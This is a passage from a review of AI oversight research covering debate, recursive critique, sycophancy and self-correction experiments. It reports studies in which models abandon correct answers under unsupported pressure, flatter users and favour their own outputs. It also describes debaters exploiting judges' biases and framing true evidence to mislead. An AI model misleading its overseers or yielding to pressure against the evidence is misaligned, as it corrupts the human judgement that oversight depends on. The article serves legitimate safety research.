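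Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The proof's bound on Bob's effort includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but gives no practical way to construct it. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original theorem caused by a faulty definition of stability.

### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

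*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same kind of problem. Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers in some field support a claim, and she names 66 that do. If fewer than half of the 99 actually support it, at least 17 of her 66 must not. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have more than a one-in-four chance of exposing a false statement, without knowing in advance which ones are false.

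If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Bob can then object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses. Even if she was honest and right about the 50 papers, she has to find an argument that one mistake wouldn't overturn.

When one of the 66 papers is itself hard to judge, Alice breaks the claim about it into further subclaims. Three levels like the first produce about 970,000 basic claims. If Alice's original claim is false, a random path through the levels has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false basic claim, so checking about 300 paths, with one human judgement each, would expose the falsehood about 99% of the time. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question separately.

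Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules can do substantially better if human judgement is a black box, so that the debaters and the judge can ask for verdicts but can't inspect how people reach them. This supports Barnes and Christiano's suspicion about random checks. This limit also excludes many good arguments, such as a proof with a thousand steps that must all be correct. There ρ is 1,000, so a random check would have little chance of finding a single mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having models write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

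Replacing the second debater does not remove this restriction. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on having two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They designed methods in which one model proves its answer to a much weaker verifier. Those methods also need either a result that holds even when some judgements are wrong, or a source of judgements with a special mathematical structure that human opinion is unlikely to have.

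### Critiques of critiques

Recursive critique makes the judge's task easier in a different way. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (February 2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues started from the common view that checking an answer is easier than producing it. A critique also has to be produced, so they proposed that "critique of critique is easier than critique itself". They also hypothesized that this continues at higher levels, so that judging a critique of a critique is easier still.

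Proponents of this view give the example of a long mathematical proof. Reviewing it from scratch is hard, but a reader can concentrate on the important steps that a critique identifies. They also compare the process to a company in which managers assess their subordinates' reports without checking every detail.

Recursive critique begins with two answers to a question. A critic compares them, explains its assessment and gives its own answer. At the next level, another critic reads both answers and two such critiques, then gives its own answer. A third-level critic has six texts to read. Wen and colleagues suggest that the task may still get easier because each level organises the material for the next and draws attention to general principles, and because the critic makes a comparison, which people often find easier than an absolute judgement.

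Unlike the judge in a debate, a critic in recursive critique can reject both sides. That is useful when both answers are wrong, but nobody has a stake in exposing a bad critique. The hypothesis is most plausible when a critique makes a specific accusation that a reader can check, such as that line 3 of a proof divides by the wrong number. If the critique says that the whole proof is correct, confirming this may take as much work as reviewing the proof. If two critics miss the same mistake, their critiques give the next critic no reason to look for it.

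Wen and colleagues leave the best number of levels in the chain to later research. In their tests of people judging AI-written answers, a third level did not reliably help. In practice, someone has to decide when the latest critique is clear enough to judge. Stopping as soon as the judge feels confident would be risky, because the judge in the holiday example could feel sure of Bali before hearing about the passport.

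### The judgement that remains

Both methods end with a judge who has to decide something for themselves. In the debate about primes, the judge has to see that 15 is divisible by 3, and Bob can't do this for the judge by repeating the claim, for the reason Carroll's Tortoise illustrates. Someone who thinks revision must come from the reasoner's own judgement can therefore accept debate as a way of giving the judge an easier question. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that no argument moves every possible mind can also accept it, because debate only needs a judge who usually responds correctly to the last step.

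The last step of a debate can be much easier to judge than the original question. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The models agree that a certain object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but they disagree about whether the object is unique. A judge can see that its uniqueness follows from the points they agree on without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and ask whether a model could slip a hidden flaw past such a judge.

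Judges with strong opinions can get even simple questions wrong. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a debater may rely on premises that both models accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them or choosing better ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) warns that advanced models may learn to exploit people's biases, which it calls judge hacking.

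Stable arguments can withstand some scattered mistakes by judges, but they don't protect against a mistake that all the judges share. In Li and colleagues' model, a basic claim counts as true if the human judge says it is. If everyone who might judge it holds the same false belief, a debater can win by appealing to that belief, and repeating the debate won't help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems their method doesn't solve.

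A judge can also reach the right verdict and still be misled. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the way a model frames true evidence can affect how people interpret it. For example, a debater might convince a doctor, correctly, that most studies found a drug effective, but describe the results in a way that makes a small benefit seem large. The rules reward the debater for being right about the studies but don't correct the doctor's inflated impression of the benefit.

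## Do models tell sound criticism from unsound?

A well-designed debate makes the judge's question easier, but the judge still has to side with the better argument. Similarly, a model that reads a critique of its answer has to accept sound criticism and reject unsound criticism. Most experiments have measured only one of these abilities, either how often models give in to bad criticism or how much they use good criticism.

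### Challenges that give no reason

In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues had models answer questions and then asked them, "Are you sure?" Across ten models and seven tasks, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). The question contains no evidence about the answer, so researchers usually treat such changes as a sign of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user even against the evidence.

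But a model that changes its answer after an empty challenge may have gone back and found a real error. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested for this by asking models whether a counter in a simple program would end above a certain number after many rounds, then disagreeing with the answer without giving a reason. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, by 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently and by 65 points when the user mildly questioned the answer. After most of the polite challenges, 70–91% of Sonnet's replies contained fresh calculations, compared with 15% when nobody challenged it, and most of those replies reached the right answer. When the user stated the opposite answer, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and mostly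 without showing any working.

Sonnet's revisions tracked the correct answers even though it had no argument to assess. It seems to have treated disagreement as a reason to recalculate, and it might have done the same after unsound criticism. Recalculating makes criticism useful, but it doesn't show that Sonnet can tell sound criticism from unsound.

Another of Huang and Zhang's tests comes closer to showing that a model can tell sound reasoning from unsound. In 21 versions of the counter problem, they replaced Sonnet's answer with a full derivation that was either correct or contained an error in one round, then challenged the result in two different ways. Sonnet corrected the faulty derivation in 57% of its replies to one challenge and 38% to the other, but abandoned the correct one in only 6% and 4%. The derivations looked alike, so Sonnet was probably responding to whether the working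 was sound. However, the challenges had less effect on a wrong answer with a derivation than on a wrong number alone, by 29 and 41 points.

### Arguments for wrong answers

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, gave models actual arguments to assess. They took 2,052 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, and tested seven models in two stages:

1. They told a model to write an argument for a wrong option, in one, three, five or ten sentences. They dropped the cases in which it refused.
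2. In a new session, the model answered the question. If it was right, they showed it the argument, introduced only as reasoning that supports another choice, and asked again.

Nobody told the model that it was wrong or asked whether it was sure. The argument was anonymous in one version, and in another the prompt attributed it to the model itself in an earlier session. The table shows how many correct answers each model abandoned.

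| Model | Anonymous argument | Same argument, labelled as the model's own | Most effective argument from any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | 28.1% |

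Labelling the argument as the model's own made every model give in more often, by 7.1 points on average. The argument was the same, so its quality can't explain the increase. The argument's length made little difference overall. Models abandoned 48.4% of their right answers after a one-sentence argument and 50.2% after a ten-sentence one. But the two smallest Qwen models gave in about 10 points more often to the longest arguments than to the shortest.

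For the last column, Nikeghbal and colleagues chose, for each question, the ten-sentence argument that had changed the most models' answers. They chose and tested the arguments on the same models, so some increase was inevitable. GPT-5.1 wrote nearly a quarter of the chosen arguments but was among the hardest models to mislead. In general, the model reading an argument mattered much more than the model that wrote it.

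The subject also mattered a lot. Models abandoned 20.9% of their right answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest this is because a model can verify a calculation, whereas moral questions leave more room for plausible counterarguments. Some of the official answers on moral disputes may also be open to reasonable doubt.

These figures are all harm rates. Nikeghbal and colleagues did not test whether good arguments would have corrected the models' wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B's rate is still nearly enough to show that it doesn't tell sound arguments from unsound ones, because it could hardly have revised more often even if it accepted every sound argument. Qwen3.5-35B's rate of 17.5% is harder to interpret, because it could come from a model that assessed arguments carefully or from one that almost never changed its answer. The researchers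 also switched off the modes in which models reason at length before answering, so the models had less opportunity to check what they read.

However, reasoning first does not reliably prevent the problem. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked five reasoning models questions about images, such as clock faces and pathology slides. After a right answer, a user insisted on a wrong one, sometimes claiming authority or saying that others agreed. The rate at which models adopted the wrong answer ranged from 10.8% (Grok 4.2) to 54.5% (Mistral Small 4). Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did so well on the counter problems, adopted it 51.2% of the time. The user's claim had often altered the reasoning as well as the answer. When Islam and colleagues restored the models' original reasoning on a set of visual maths problems, 79.2% of the wrong answers became right again.

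The wording around a criticism can also do more harm than the criticism itself. In *Who Flips?*, even the neutral introduction to the argument hinted that the first answer was wrong. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) describes a test that separated such hints from the criticism. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4T and GPT-5.2, never gave up a right answer after reading criticism of their reasoning unless the prompt also said that their earlier evaluation was incorrect. The samples were small, with 20 right answers per model in the main test, but the result suggests that critics could do less harm by describing a problem without saying that the answer is wrong.

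### Good feedback that goes unused

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied the opposite failure, in which models don't benefit from sound criticism. It tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7, with and without extended reasoning. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the error, using the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. The model could try up to ten times and see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

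Scores usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below what the models could have achieved by using all the feedback. Even the best models remained 15–25% below that level on the 2024 AIME and 3–8% below it on a set of difficult science questions. For the questions that Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning never got right, Jiang and colleagues attributed most failures to the model not using clear and accurate feedback, and a smaller share to faults in the feedback.

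Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems when the feedback included explanations, compared with 46.6% when it was told only that its answer was wrong, a difference of eight problems out of 30. The model was told it was wrong in both conditions, so the explanations must have contributed something beyond pressure to change. But Jiang and colleagues did not test false explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether Maverick would have followed those as often.

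A model can also accept a criticism and still fail to correct the error. When asked to multiply numbers under the rules of base 16, no model got more than 20% of the problems right after ten attempts, perhaps because the models couldn't do a step correctly even when they knew it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that overconfidence and unfamiliar subject matter did not explain why models failed to use feedback.

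Both experiments tested Llama 3.3 70B. It abandoned about three-quarters of its right answers after reading wrong arguments, but it also improved less than it could have when given good feedback. Making such a model less likely to change its answers would protect the right ones but could leave even more errors uncorrected, and making it more likely to change them could have the opposite effect.

### How confidence affects revision

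Whether a model gives in seems to depend partly on how confident it was to begin with. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B advice about the latitudes of cities from an invented model, and in some trials they hid Gemma's first answer from it. In those trials, Gemma switched after 85.0% of contrary advice, more than twice as often as when it could see its answer. It nearly always switched when its initial confidence was below a certain level, and abruptly stopped switching above that level.

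Bayes's rule gives the level at which it should have stopped. Suppose there are two options, the model's confidence in its answer is p, and an adviser who is right with probability a disagrees. If the adviser's opinion is independent evidence, then

odds that the model's answer is right = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)/a

These odds favour the original answer whenever p is greater than a. In other words, the model should keep its answer if it is more confident than the adviser is accurate. Gemma needed to be far more confident than that before it usually kept its answer:

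| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence at which it should start keeping its answer | Confidence at which Gemma did so |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

When Gemma was less than 77% confident, it usually followed an adviser that was right 50% of the time on questions with two options. It should have ignored this advice, which was no better than a coin toss.

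Kumaran and colleagues also compared Gemma's changes in confidence with those of an ideal reasoner. Contrary advice lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice had close to the right effect. If Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. A fall 2.6 times as large would leave its confidence at about 36%, and it would switch answers. When Gemma could see its first answer, it was more confident overall, but contrary advice still had about twice the effect it should have had.

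Newer models also give in more when they are unsure. Huang and Zhang asked ten models for moral verdicts and then stated the opposite opinion. This changed the verdicts about 40 points more often when a model had earlier given mixed answers than when its answers had all agreed. The opposing opinion still changed 17.5% more of Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts even in cases where all 21 of its earlier answers had agreed.

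Because of this pattern, a model that tends to be more confident when it is right will mostly give up wrong answers, even if it doesn't assess the criticism at all.

Models are better at telling sound criticism from unsound when they can easily check the answer themselves. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, then presented the wrong answer as the model's own choice. Gemma changed this answer 74.5% of the time, but its real, correct answer only 8.8% of the time. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that models reject a mistaken majority's answer when they can check it themselves. When they couldn't, all six methods of making them less conformist also made them less likely to accept correct answers from others.

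### What persuades models and what persuades people

A critic that convinces people might not convince a model. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared people and models using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark replies that changed their minds. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't, and told eight models to play the poster and judge each reply. The models' agreement with the real posters scored between 0.08 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

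Longer replies and replies with links persuaded both people and models more often. Beyond that, their tastes differed:

- **New material:** People were more likely to be persuaded by replies whose words differed from those of the original post. Models preferred replies that stayed closer to it.
- **Assertive language:** Words such as "certainly" made replies slightly more persuasive to people but had no reliable effect on models.
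- **Emotion:** Purely emotional replies persuaded people 41.7% of the time and models 24.3%, though only about 1% of replies were of this kind.
- **Credibility:** Combining personal experience, expertise or cited authorities with other appeals worked better on models than on people.

Lists and other formatting had a similar small effect on both, although it was statistically clear only for the models.

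These results show that many features other than soundness can affect a model's verdict. They don't show who judged the arguments better, because a poster can be persuaded by a bad argument. The model's role matters too. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight became harder to persuade.

### Testing both kinds of criticism

A few experiments have measured helpful and harmful changes in the same models. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* had four small models answer questions, see the answers of six invented peers and answer again. When the peers disagreed among themselves, the harm rate was 15.6% and the repair rate was 32.7%. Six wrong peers raised the harm rate to 62.9%, while six right peers raised the repair rate only to 51.5%. This comparison puts the right peers at a slight disadvantage, since the questions a model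 gets wrong are probably harder.

The models behind these averages behaved very differently. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when all its peers were right, but gave up 95.5% of its right answers when they were all wrong. Under the same conditions, Gemma-2-9B corrected only 5.0% of its wrong answers and gave up 18.4% of its right ones. Qwen almost always switched to its peers' answer and Gemma usually kept its own, with little sign that either checked whether the peers were right. However, the peers gave no reasons, so the models could assess only the answers themselves.

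*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested models with both unsupported challenges and real evidence. When a model was right, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure, and when it was wrong, it received a relevant passage, such as the opening of an encyclopedia article. A third condition presented the same passage as the user's own opinion. The results are averages over four sets of questions.

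| Model | Right answers lost to pressure | Wrong answers corrected by evidence | Corrected when the evidence was the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models changed their answers more often in response to empty pressure than to evidence. Qwen3-8B did much better, with a gap of nearly 37 points in favour of evidence. On algebra questions, it changed only 3.9% of its right answers and corrected 67.3% of its wrong ones. But the gap doesn't cleanly measure how well the model tells sound criticism from unsound, because the evidence was longer than the pressure and contained new information. The evidence was also given in response to wrong answers, and the pressure in response to right ones. A misleading passage as long as the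 evidence might have changed just as many answers.

### Whether training helps

Ma and colleagues trained these models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. Training only for resistance often made them worse at accepting evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, it cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of giving in to pressure by 32.9 points, but also cut its rate of correcting answers when given evidence by 53.7 points. The researchers found that many of the same internal components were involved in both kinds of change, which may explain why it is hard to suppress one without the other.

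Training for both goals together worked better, improving both abilities in nine of the 16 combinations of model and question set. On questions about little-known people and things, the share of right answers that Llama-3.1-8B abandoned under pressure fell by 46.9 points, and the share of wrong answers it corrected after seeing evidence rose by 13.5 points. Qwen3-8B, which had the best balance to start with, improved in both abilities on only one of the four question sets.

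Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, rewarded models for how their answers changed after criticism:

| Change after criticism | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong to right | +1 |
| Right to right | +0.6 |
| Wrong to wrong | −0.1 |
| Right to wrong | −1 |

A reward based only on the final answer is the same whether a model corrected an error or was right all along, and whether it abandoned a right answer or was wrong from the start. ReCrit rewards these four cases differently. Its small penalty for staying wrong encourages the model to try again, but in Xu and colleagues' tests a larger penalty led to fewer corrections and more harmful changes.

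They trained two Qwen3.5 models and tested them on chemistry, biology and earth science questions. The 9-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after criticism rose from 45.4% to 55.6%. Its approximate repair and harm rates, worked out from the published averages, show where the gain came from:

| Version of the 9B model | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 6% |
| Rewarded only for the final answer | 7% | 8% |
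| Rewarded for changes, with ReCrit's full weighting | 15% | 4% |
| The same, plus a model that settles the final answer | 25% | 10% |

Rewarding only the final answer made the model change more answers, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. ReCrit's reward tripled the repair rate while lowering the harm rate. The extra model in the last row reads the question and the candidate answers and reasons briefly before choosing one. It raised accuracy further but more than doubled the harm rate, and part of its contribution is a fresh attempt at the question.

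The critic's messages in ReCrit were fixed templates that disagreed with the answer, agreed with it or asked the model to verify it. They contained no facts or arguments about the question, and Xu and colleagues mixed them so that the model could not rely on their tone. The model therefore learned when to trust its own answer and when to change it, much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on the counter problems, but it did not have to learn which criticisms were sound.

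Developers may also be able to improve a model's revisions without training it. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that adds a checklist of claims and a rule for deciding when to revise. When Gemini 4.0 Argon received mistaken criticism of code changes, the method cut its rate of wrongly reversed verdicts from 8.9% to zero. On open-ended questions, the rate fell from 8.5% to 3.6%. Results from a separate coding test with hidden checks make it less likely that these drops came from simply ignoring all criticism. The share of completed tasks rose for three of the four models and fell by about two points for the other.

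The best evidence that models can tell sound reasoning from unsound is still Sonnet's response to the correct and faulty derivations, but those derivations argued for its answer rather than criticizing it. Qwen3-8B's preference for evidence over pressure is encouraging, but that experiment was less well controlled. Training can clearly improve the balance between repair and harm in small models, but these experiments don't show whether it also makes them better judges of criticism.

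## Does the critic have to be separate?

On the counter problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found many of its own errors after a user merely questioned its answer. If that is enough, a model might not need a separate critic.

If an accountant's report uses last year's tax rate, a colleague might notice because they have seen the new rate, because they don't tend to make that mistake, or because they are reading someone else's work. A separate model could also have new information, make different errors from the answering model, or read the answer as an outsider. What developers should build depends on which of these matters most. If reading as an outsider is enough, they can show a model its own answer as though someone else had written it. If new information helps most, a search engine or a test might work as well as a second model. They need a different model only if it matters that the critic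 makes different errors.

### Self-correction in 2023

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, with no outside help. GPT-4's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On a set of common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Accuracy rose only when the researchers used the answer key to stop the models from revising right answers. They concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

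Some of the gains other researchers had reported from self-correction came from extra information. In one writing task, the revision request described the requirements more fully than the original request had. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description in the original request, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

They also had three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticise one another's solutions. Each copy was reviewing work it hadn't written, but all three were the same model with the same information. After nine answers in total, the copies scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

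Detecting an error and fixing it were also largely separate abilities in older models. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but fixed only 26.8%. When it was also given its own prediction of where the error was, that fell to 15.5%. A DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed only 16.7% of its errors, perhaps because the few questions it got wrong were the hardest.

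Training has improved models' ability to correct themselves since 2023. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they often question a step and go back. Researchers can also train self-correction directly, as with SCoRe, which came within two points of Xi and colleagues' separately trained critic on competition mathematics.

### The same error in two places

A model might leave an error in its answer because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't check what it has already written. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same wrong answer either at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which it then answered. The model objected that the answer is 2 when the user's message stated that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply stated this, it stopped there without correcting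 the error.

Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%. The average for 14 open models, none of them reasoning models, was 64.5%. The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

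These models corrected the same errors when they came from a user, so they must have had the knowledge to do so. Tsui also found that adding the single word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With Qwen3-14B's reasoning mode off, adding it raised the share of correct final answers from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% the model reached with reasoning on. "Wait" doesn't indicate where the error is or what the right answer is, so the model must already have been able to work these out.

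However, the word "Wait" hints that something is wrong, and every case in this benchmark did contain an error. The figures therefore don't show how often the word would make a model abandon a right answer. It might cause some such mistakes, as other challenges that give no reason do.

In Burge's example, a juror who finds that a belief rests on bad evidence has an immediate reason to drop it. These models often failed earlier, because they didn't check what they had written for faults.

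### Why the ability lies dormant

Tsui's explanation is that training examples rarely show anyone correcting themselves. People who write example answers for a model usually write polished ones. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in several collections of training examples. The typical example contained none of these words in the ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models.

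To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and the model's blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model got better at correcting mathematical errors, so it had apparently learned a habit of checking rather than much mathematics. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some corrected errors in their own replies slightly more often than errors in a user's message.

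Tsui also found that a model's internal activity differs depending on whether an error is in the user's message or the model's own reply. Shifting this activity towards the pattern for user messages made two small models correct more of the errors in their own replies, with no change to the text. Adding "Wait" barely changed this pattern, so it probably works in a different way.

Petrova and Vejsiu proposed a mathematical explanation in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (July 2026). As a model writes, its internal state at each step depends on its state at the step before. Petrova and Vejsiu treat an error as a small push on that state and ask whether the following steps shrink or amplify it. They summarise the effect of all the steps in one number, the spectral radius ρ. If ρ is below 1, the push fades and the model can detect the error. If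 ρ is 1 or more, the push persists and the model continues as though the error were correct. They argue that a user's error escapes this amplification because it arrives as text for the model to assess.

They also state that a word like "Wait" triggers self-correction only if

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

where κ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the word disturbs the model's state. But their proof first derives that κ must be *below* this value and then asserts the opposite. The formula also gives an odd result. Whenever a model has the blind spot, ρ is at least 1, so the right-hand side is zero or negative and any word that disturbs the state at all should work equally well. Tsui found that "But" and "However" worked less well than "Wait".

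Another difficulty is that Tsui inserted the errors in both versions of the test, so an account of what happens when a model generates an error doesn't obviously explain the difference between them. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions came close to the measured blind spots of four language models, so ρ may measure something real, but for now their explanation is a conjecture.

### How much an outsider's position helps

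Tsui's result suggests that showing a model its own work as if it came from someone else could be a simple substitute for a separate critic. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models flagged more errors this way than when they were told to distrust themselves. The experiment had only 30 cases per setting. It also assumed that someone had already located the wrong claim, which is often the hardest part of a critic's job.

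The benefit looks much smaller for models' own errors. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to recognise the rest, wherever the errors appeared. The 64.5% figure is for planted errors, many of which the models would probably never have made.

Correcting a reply while writing it also differs from reviewing a finished answer on request. Tsui's models had to interrupt their own replies to correct them, whereas a user's message naturally calls for a response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of whose text it is.

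In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The model did some reviews in the session that had produced the text, with the whole conversation visible, and others in a fresh session with only the text. The fresh-session reviews found 27% of the errors and the same-session reviews found 28%. On a score that also penalizes false reports, the fresh-session reviews led 28.6 to 27.1, a difference that could easily be chance.

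A fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7. Song at first also reported a clear advantage over a single review in the original session, but withdrew that claim after rechecking the records. So a model that has already reviewed its work once may do better to start a fresh session than to review again in the same one, but a fresh session doesn't seem to improve much on a first review.

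### What the critic knows

A separate critic that has no more information than the answering model can make the answers worse. Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, had seven small and medium-sized open models translate sentences from parliamentary records. Each model then revised its translations using comments from itself and from the other six. The critics saw only the original sentence and the translation, so they had no more information than the translator. In one example, the critic pointed out that the translation said heart disease kills more people than any other single factor, while the German original meant more than all the others combined. An automatic measure scored the results out of 100.

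| Version of the translation | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.46 |
| Revised after the translator's own criticism | 81.40 |
| Revised after criticism, average over critics | 82.13 |
| Revised after the best separate critic's comments | 83.32 |

Separate critics lowered translation quality less than self-criticism did. But even with the best critics, which Liu and colleagues picked after seeing the results, average quality was slightly below that of the original translations. When the translators tried again without any comments, quality rose by 0.39 points on a sample of 2,700 translations, so the comments must have caused the harm.

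Some successes don't show in the averages. The weakest translator, Mistral-7B, improved from 79.26 to 80.53 with the best separate critics, but fell to 75.16 when it criticized its own work. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the comments in a short and a long form with the same score, main problem and recommendation, revisions scored 83.30 after the short comments and 80.67 after the long ones. Extra detail may lead a translator to change parts of a sentence that were fine. No people rated the translations, so how much these differences mean depends on how well the automatic measures track quality.

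Outside feedback helped much more in an experiment where the model that wrote it had also planted the flaws. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash add four kinds of flaw to answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. For example, a database command that deletes inactive users could become one that deletes every user. Gemini also wrote feedback that a user might give about each flaw. Two models then tried to improve the answers with and without that feedback.

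| Model revising the answer | Flaws fixed without feedback | Flaws fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |

The gains were about 9 and 35 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the feedback and was also one of the two models that used it, so its own gain can't have come from a different model's reasoning. The feedback helped because Gemini had planted the flaw and already had its location.

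Don-Yehiya and colleagues also varied how much the feedback revealed. On a smaller sample, Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2% of the flaws with no feedback, 59.5% when told only that a problem existed, 65.9% when the feedback described the problem, and 80.8% when it explained the solution. About a third of the total gain therefore came from being told that a problem existed. A self-critic usually lacks even that information, because it has to decide for itself whether the answer needs fixing.

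Real users' feedback raised the rates from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less certain, because the judging model's verdicts on whether a problem was fixed often differed from a human annotator's. In the main experiment, every planted flaw was real and the feedback about it was meant to be accurate, so the models had little chance to follow bad advice. The translation critics could be wrong, which may explain the different results as much as their lack of extra information does.

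### Favouring one's own work

A model might also be a poor critic of its own answers because it overrates them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Even models whose answers were among the weakest overrated their own.

The comparison with other judges matters because a strong model can be right to prefer its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much earlier research failed to separate bias from real differences in quality. Models may also favour their own text because they tend to find its phrasing predictable. But in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own work when the texts compared were similarly predictable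 to them. The bias was clear for programming and very slight for health questions. It was stronger when the judge recognised the text as its own.

Not every model has this bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 models favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed no clear bias either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own output down the most. Developers who want a model to criticise its own work would therefore have to test that model for bias.

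Switching to a critic from the same model family may not remove the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined models that judge descriptions of images. In nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen models, the judge favoured the other model's descriptions.

### Errors that both models miss

An unbiased critic can still miss an error because it has the same knowledge gap as the answering model. Adding "Wait" or moving the text to a user's message won't help, because neither model would recognise the error, wherever it appeared.

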